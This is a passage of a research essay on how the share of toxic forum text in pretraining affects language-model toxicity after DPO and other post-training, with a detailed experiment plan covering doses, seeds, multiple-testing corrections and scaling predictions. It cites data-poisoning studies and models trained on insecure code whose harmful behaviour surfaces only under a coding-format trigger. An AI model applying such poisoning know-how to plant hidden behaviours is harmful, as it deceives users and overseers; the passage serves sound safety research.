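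Even a perfect ranking of mixtures by average loss could miss the safest one. In the 4chan results after DPO, the model with 5% toxic text had the lowest loss, at 2.70, but its ToxiGen toxicity score was 33.9, while the model with 15% had the lowest score, at 26.9. Across the five proportions, the rank correlation between loss and ToxiGen toxicity was −0.6.

A high rank correlation can also hide a mistake about which mixture is best. If small and large models order six mixtures identically except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is still 0.94. A correlation that high is good enough for avoiding bad mixtures, but it is less useful for locating a turning point, because neighbouring doses there have similar scores and are easy to misorder.

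The type of measure affects how large a proxy has to be. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that small proxies ranked mixtures fairly consistently by their loss on a single training source. For averages over varied sources, including some absent from training, larger proxies and longer training helped greatly. Safety after post-training differs even more from the loss on one source than these averages do.

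Some models are too small for the relevant test to be informative. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, they measured loss in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters but used medical exam questions only with the largest. The smaller models, even when trained on unfiltered data, answered too poorly for the questions to show the effect of filtering. Similarly, a model too small to follow instructions would not show whether toxic pretraining data makes safety training work better.

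### What happens if the turning point moves

The invented example in which two one-way processes combine into a U-shaped curve shows how much a wrong proportion might raise toxicity. In that example, toxicity after post-training was (30 + 2p)·(0.2 + 0.8·exp(−p/5)) percent when p percent of the training data was harmful, and it was lowest when p was about 15.

Now suppose a larger model learns to recognise toxicity from half as much toxic text, so the constant 5 becomes 2.5. Setting the slope to zero gives (20 + 1.6p)·exp(−p/2.5) = 1, so the best proportion is about 9%.

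| Harmful proportion | Toxicity, small model | Toxicity, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

A developer who kept the proportion at 15% would get a toxicity of 12.1%, about 14% higher than the 10.6% at the new optimum. The mistake would be hard to notice, because the larger model would still be less toxic than the small one and much less toxic than a model trained on clean text.

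The best proportion could also be higher in the larger model. If the constant were 10, the best proportion would be about 25%, and keeping 15% would give 7% more toxicity than necessary. Matching the number of toxic tokens could be a far bigger mistake than matching the proportion. At 0.015% toxic text, all three versions of the model would have a toxicity of almost 30%, so the developer would lose almost all the benefit.

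The best proportion might fall as models grow, for two reasons. The biography experiments suggest that larger models can learn from rarer data, and larger models have more dimensions in which to keep toxicity separate from other concepts. In Li and colleagues' toy model, going from four dimensions to eight would cut the lowest possible average entanglement from 0.43 to 0.21. But larger models also represent more features, which has the opposite effect, and Li and colleagues list the relationship between the number of features, model size and entanglement as an open question.

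### Safety curves at more than one model size

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how the turning point of a safety curve changes with model size. Several have varied both dose and model size, but each lacks something needed to measure this.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) comes fairly close to testing whether a best proportion carries over from small models to large ones. The researchers fine-tuned models of many sizes from several families at several poisoning rates, and measured how much of the harmful behaviour each learned. On average, larger models learned more of it from data that taught them to answer harmful questions or to express a biased sentiment. The Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, so whether larger models learn more or less of the behaviour may depend on the family.

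However, their main analysis cannot show whether the turning point moves with model size. It averages over all nonzero poisoning rates, or adjusts for the rate while assuming that size has the same effect at every rate. If small models were worst at one rate and large models at another, the analysis would hide the difference. Plotting a separate dose-response curve for each size would be the natural way to look for it.

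Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering medical training data across a wide range of model sizes. In their largest models, removing individual medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. But they compared model sizes using only filtered and unfiltered data, and two doses are too few to show whether a response reverses direction. They varied the amount removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, only in models with 521 million parameters. They also measured medical knowledge rather than harmful behaviour.

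Clarke and colleagues found non-monotonic curves in both Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen, with 8 billion. Qwen began to learn the German trait from about 500 poisoned lists when there were plenty of clean ones, while Gemma needed a few thousand. The models come from different developers and had different training settings, so this difference may have nothing to do with size.

The inoculation experiment found that the dose-response curve turned at 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, but it measured that curve only in the 120-billion-parameter model. The method was less successful in the 30- and 550-billion-parameter models. Without dose-response curves for those models, it is impossible to tell whether the method works less well in them or 300 million tokens was the wrong dose.

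## Designing a data-mixture experiment

A new experiment could test whether model toxicity rises again at high proportions of toxic text, and whether the best proportion changes with model size. This protocol is for toxic forum text in pretraining, but most of its steps would also suit fine-tuning data.

### What to fix before training

A researcher who picks the endpoint after seeing the results can usually find a turn somewhere, so these choices should come first:

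| Item | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep some toxic forum posts in the pretraining data of a model that will later receive DPO |
| Dose | Toxic posts as a share of all training tokens |
| Main endpoint | Average toxicity score on ToxiGen after DPO, from 0 to 100 |
| Smallest effect that matters | 2.5 points |
| Default | No toxic posts, if the result is inconclusive |

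The smallest effect that matters should depend on the decision the experiment will inform. For example, a developer might ask how large a drop in toxicity would justify the trouble of keeping offensive text. The 2.5-point threshold used here is also close to the 2.46-point rise that Li and colleagues found after DPO when the share of 4chan text increased from 15% to 20%.

Every arm trains on 25.7 billion tokens, of which 70% is C4 and 30% is forum text. Toxic posts replace harmless posts of similar style, which controls for training length, the amount of clean text and the style of the forum. A dose of 30% requires 7.7 billion toxic tokens. If there are too few toxic posts, the researcher can repeat them, but the number of repeats must be the same at every dose. *Olmix* cites evidence that up to four passes through the same text barely affect ordinary performance, so 1.9 billion distinct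 toxic tokens might be enough.

The zero arm should use the most thorough filter the developer would apply in practice. It will still contain some toxic text that the filter missed.

### Choosing the doses

The suspected turning point is between 10% and 15%, so a reasonable first set of doses is 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Four of these are at or below that range and two are above it, so neither the fall nor the rise would depend on a single arm. The doses are closest together at the low end, where most practical choices are. Similarly, More and colleagues advise toxicologists who suspect a turning point to test enough low doses, with adequate spacing between them.

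An experiment with too few low doses can miss a benefit. In *Hormesis*, a 2018 history of the idea, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese reports that studies with one dose below the toxic threshold found a maximum benefit of about 20% over controls, while those with six or seven such doses found about 60%. Some of that increase may come from picking the highest of several noisy results. Calabrese, who has long argued that hormesis is common, also says researchers usually need preliminary experiments to find the right dose range.

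A more formal way to choose doses is to use optimal design theory to calculate which doses, and how many observations at each, would estimate a chosen quantity most precisely. *A web-based tool for designing experimental studies to detect hormesis* (Casero-Alonso, Pepelyshev and Wong, 2018) applies this method to a test of how waste water affects reproduction in water fleas. The original test had five equal groups. To detect a benefit at low doses, the best design for one plausible curve divided about 80% of the observations between zero and a single low dose. The original design was 51% as efficient, so it would need about twice as many observations for the same precision.

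The best design depends on the assumed dose-response curve. When Casero-Alonso and colleagues optimized a design for one equation but the true curve was a particular version of another, the design was only 10% to 13% efficient, while five equal groups would have been 61% efficient. *Optimal experimental design strategies for detecting hormesis* (Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong, 2011) reduces this risk with "maximin" designs, which maximize the lowest efficiency across several plausible curves.

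Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, also look for a design that works for many curves. They recommend putting 19.6% of observations at zero, 19.6% at the highest possible dose and 7.6% at each of eight doses between them. But their method assumes a log-logistic curve, and they warn that it fails when the response is non-monotonic.

Nobody knows what equation relates the dose of toxic training data to model safety, so a first experiment should spread its runs fairly evenly across doses. A later experiment can concentrate its runs at zero and the most promising dose.

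### How many seeds each arm needs

If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect, the number of seeds per arm is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7·σ²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both arms. The table applies the formula to three differences from the 4chan study, with a minimum of two seeds so that the noise can be estimated.

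| Seed standard deviation | Fall after DPO (11.98 points) | Rise after DPO (2.46 points) | Rise after fine-tuning (0.75 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 112 |

The fall is easy to detect. Detecting the rise after DPO takes 3 seeds per arm if the standard deviation is 1 point and 11 if it is 2 points. Detecting the rise after fine-tuning could take more than 100 seeds per arm, which is a good reason not to design an experiment to measure it.

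The formula treats σ as known, so it is too optimistic for very small samples. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary t-test on two arms would detect the 2.46-point rise only 62% of the time. Estimating the noise from all six arms raises this to 79%, if the arms are about equally noisy.

Little evidence exists about the likely size of σ. In *No Safe Dose*, the rates of unsafe images from two training seeds differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at three doses. Those models were image generators without safety training, so a language model after DPO could vary much more. The first stage of the experiment therefore has to measure the noise as well as the curve.

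### Twelve doses or six

Each of Li and colleagues' runs took up to 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. An experiment with 24 such runs would take up to 4,608 GPU-hours, twice as much as their 12 runs, and could test 12 doses with two seeds each or six doses with four. The comparison below assumes evenly spaced doses from 0% to 30%.

| | 12 doses, 2 seeds | 6 doses, 4 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between doses (percentage points) | 2.7 | 6 |
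| Difference between two arms detectable with 80% power, if σ = 1 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the bend in a fitted quadratic | 14% larger | Baseline |
| Doses beyond the three needed to fit a quadratic | 9 | 3 |

Twelve doses give a much better check on the shape of the curve than six and lose little precision in fitting it, but six are better for comparing one arm with another.

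Toxicologists have studied the same choice between testing more doses and using more animals per dose. *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs* (Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues, 2005) simulated experiments that divided about 80 animals among four to ten doses. The total number of animals mattered most, and spreding them over more doses did not make the estimates worse. Using more doses also limited the effect of an error in any one group. But when the standard deviation was 18% or more of the average response, experiments with more doses were more likely to miss the effect. Slob and colleagues suggest six doses as a compromise in that case.

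A deviation of 2 points across seeds is only about 7% of a toxicity score of 30, so that problem might not arise here. However, Slob and colleagues simulated only monotonic curves, and a shallow turn is harder to detect than a steady rise. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* also reports that curve fitting was more successful when studies had more dose groups with fewer animals in each. This may be partly because a bad fit is harder to detect with small groups.

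### A coarse stage and a refined stage

Splitting the 24 runs into two stages combines some of the advantages of both plans:

| Stage | Doses | Seeds per dose | Runs | Maximum GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 2 | 12 | 2,304 |
| Refined | 0%, the most promising dose and one higher dose | 4 | 12 | 2,304 |

The coarse stage finds the promising range and estimates the noise. The refined stage tests whether the promising dose is safer than a zero dose, and whether toxicity rises again at the higher dose. If the safest arm in the coarse stage is 2%, the developer should add doses such as 0.5% and 1% before going further. If it is 30%, the range did not extend high enough. If the zero arm is safest, the developer can stop and filter out the harmful data, because filtering is already the default.

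The final test should use only the new models from the refined stage, because new seeds remove the bias that comes from picking the best-scoring dose. Suppose all five nonzero doses have the same true toxicity and the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points. With two seeds per dose, the best-scoring dose will by chance look about 1.6 points safer than it is, on average.

The coarse stage gives only a rough estimate of the noise. With six arms and two seeds each, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. A cautious researcher could plan with 1.4 times the estimate, which the true value would exceed about one time in five. This roughly doubles the number of seeds needed. If the standard deviation used for planning is 2 points, the refined stage needs 11 seeds for each of its three arms, and the whole experiment grows to 45 runs and 8,640 GPU-hours.

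### What MCP-Mod can and cannot show

Drug trials often use a method called MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedures and modelling) to study several doses when the shape of the dose-response curve is unknown. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, researchers choose a set of plausible curves before the trial begins, then test whether the results show any of these patterns, correcting for multiple tests. They fit a curve and estimate the best dose only if at least one test is significant. *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod* explains that the modelling step often averages over the candidate curves, and that a generalised version of the method handles yes-or-no outcomes and counts.

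Researchers can settle much of the design of a dose-response experiment in advance. For example, the plan for a trial of eliapixant for endometriosis pain specified four candidate dose-response curves, a significance rule and 50 participants per group, which gave about a 90% chance of detecting a response (*Efficacy and safety of eliapixant in endometriosis-associated pelvic pain*).

The first step tests each candidate with a weighted sum of the arm averages. The weights follow the candidate's shape and add up to zero, so a flat curve gives a sum near zero. The table tests three candidates on the 4chan scores for DPO on ToxiGen, with two seeds per arm and an assumed seed deviation of 2 points:

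| Candidate | Relative toxicity at 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5.8 |
| Fall to 10%, then level | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 7.0 |
| U with its lowest point at 15% | 9, 4, 1, 0, 1 | 7.0 |

All three results are far from what a flat curve would produce, but the U-shaped curve and the curve that levels off fit them equally well. MCP-Mod can therefore show that dose matters and estimate a good dose under several possible curves. To show that the curve changes direction, a researcher still has to test the fall and the rise separately.

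### Several kinds of post-training

Pretraining costs more than post-training, so each pretrained model should go through several kinds of post-training. Applying supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering separately to each of the 24 models produces 72 treated models. The researcher should also test every base model before treatment, to check the two-process explanation of a U-shaped curve. When steering, the researcher should adjust the strength for each model until all of them have the same loss on ordinary text.

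The 72 treated models come from only 24 independent pretraining runs. Repeating post-training with new seeds takes little compute, but it cannot replace more pretraining runs. Suppose pretraining and post-training each add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average over four pretrained models with one DPO run each has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The average over two pretrained models with four DPO runs each has a variance of 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, so it is less precise despite including twice as many finished models.

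### Endpoints that resemble the harmful data

Models trained on insecure code seemed safe until researchers asked them to answer in a coding format. An experiment with forum posts needs an equivalent test, such as ToxiGen prompts laid out as a thread of short anonymous replies. A reasonable set of secondary endpoints would be:

- toxicity on prompts that resemble the forum;
- toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts;
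- the success rate of jailbreaks;
- refusals of harmless requests;
- loss on ordinary web text.

More than one classifier should score the answers. *No Safe Dose* used four classifiers and required all of them to rank the arms in the same order.

Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* (Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to limit that chance, including Holm's method, which limits it to 5%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, the first two pass because they are below 0.01 and 0.0125. The third fails because it is above 0.0167. For comparing several doses with one control, the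 paper describes Dunnett's test, which accounts for the shared control group.

These corrections guard against false claims of benefit, but they also make harm harder to detect. The plan should therefore set a limit for each secondary endpoint, such as no more than 2 extra points of toxicity on forum-style prompts. A dose is acceptable only if, on every endpoint, the 95% confidence interval excludes results worse than the limit. Requiring a dose to pass every check does not increase the risk of accepting a harmful one, so these checks need no such correction. They do require more seeds, because a safe dose with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks has only a 41% chance of passing all four.

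### Recording a prediction for the largest model

To find out whether the best proportion of harmful data changes with model size, the researcher should repeat the experiment on smaller models and predict the result for a larger one. The estimates below assume that the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so a model twice as large takes four times as much compute to train.

| Parameters | Runs | Maximum GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
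|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 24 | 12 | 288 |
| 500 million | 24 | 48 | 1,152 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 192 | 4,608 |
| 2 billion | 12 | 768 | 9,216 |

The total is 84 runs and 15,264 GPU-hours. The prediction requires at least three model sizes, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Before including the smallest models, the researcher should check that post-training noticeably changes their toxicity.

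Suppose the best proportions of harmful data for the three smaller models are 14%, 12% and 10%. The trend suggests about 8% for the largest, so its 12 runs could cover 0%, 4%, 8% and 16%, with three seeds each. Before training the largest model, the researcher would publish the predicted best proportion, the predicted gap between 0% and 8%, and a range for that gap. The prediction of the best proportion would fail if the 4% or 16% arm were clearly more than 2.5 points safer than the 8% arm, since a smaller difference would not matter for the decision.

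This is a lot of training compared with ordinary work on data mixtures. *Olmix* uses 3(m + 1) small models for m data sources, so it would need only 12 for C4, harmless posts and toxic posts. But it is designed to improve an average over many tasks, and finding a shallow turn in one safety score takes more runs.

### A rule for inconclusive results

Kappenberg and colleagues point out that a non-significant difference does not show that there is no effect. To show that, a researcher has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. Let d be the toxicity of the zero arm minus that of the promising dose, so a positive d favours keeping some toxic text. The 95% confidence interval for d then leads to one of three decisions:

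| Interval for d | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 and extending past 2.5 | 0.9 to 5.3 | Keep the promising dose, if it passes the checks for harm |
| Entirely below 2.5 | −0.8 to 1.9 | Filter, because any benefit is too small to matter |
| Includes both 0 and 2.5 | −1.5 to 4.0 | Inconclusive |

An interval from 0.3 to 2.1 would also lead to filtering, because the benefit is probably real but too small to matter to the developer. To claim that the curve turns as well, the researcher must find a significant rise between the promising dose and the higher one. The developer does not need that evidence to choose the promising dose over zero.

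The plan should state how many times the results will be analyzed, because adding seeds after an inconclusive result and testing again raises the chance of an error. With two analyses, using a 97.5% interval each time keeps the overall error rate within 5%. This raises the multiplier in the seed formula from 15.7 to 19.0, so detecting the 2.46-point rise takes 4 seeds per arm instead of 3, or 13 instead of 11. If the second analysis is also inconclusive, the default applies.

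### Whether the lowest dose should be the default

One reason to default to the lowest dose is that tests can miss harm, especially when it depends on a trigger nobody has thought of. Filtering may also have little effect on output quality. In *No Safe Dose*, removing unsafe images made no measurable difference to image quality.

The benefit of toxic text also depends on post-training, which later fine-tuning can undo. After DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 11.4 points lower on ToxiGen than the C4-only model, but without any treatment it scored 8.1 points higher. If undoing DPO returned each model to its original toxicity, the toxic text would reduce average toxicity only if DPO remained intact in more than 8.1/(8.1 + 11.4), or 42%, of use. For supervised fine-tuning, where the benefit was only 1.65 points, the threshold would be 83%. A company that runs its own model can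 probably meet either threshold, but a developer that releases a model for anyone to modify cannot be sure of doing so.

The main objection to this default is that zero harmful data is not automatically safe. If the fall after DPO is real, a developer who filters it all out gives up a reduction of more than 11 points. Food regulators can largely ignore this kind of loss. More and colleagues did not consider hormesis in detail because their job is to assess the safety of food, not its benefits, but a developer choosing training data is responsible for both.

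Calabrese argues against assuming that every dose does some harm, as regulators do for radiation and many carcinogens. He proposes a compromise dose close to the one where hormesis, a beneficial effect of low doses of a harmful agent, would be greatest. If hormesis is real, many people would benefit. If harm rises in a straight line from zero, he calculates that the added cancer risk would be about 1/500 of the background risk, too small for any population study to detect. That harm could still be real, however, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the worst case for training data.

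The lowest dose is therefore a sensible default for models that others can retrain, and for dangerous technical knowledge, where filtering has worked well. The case for it is weaker for toxic language when the developer controls post-training. A promising but inconclusive result may then justify another experiment before deciding to filter everything.
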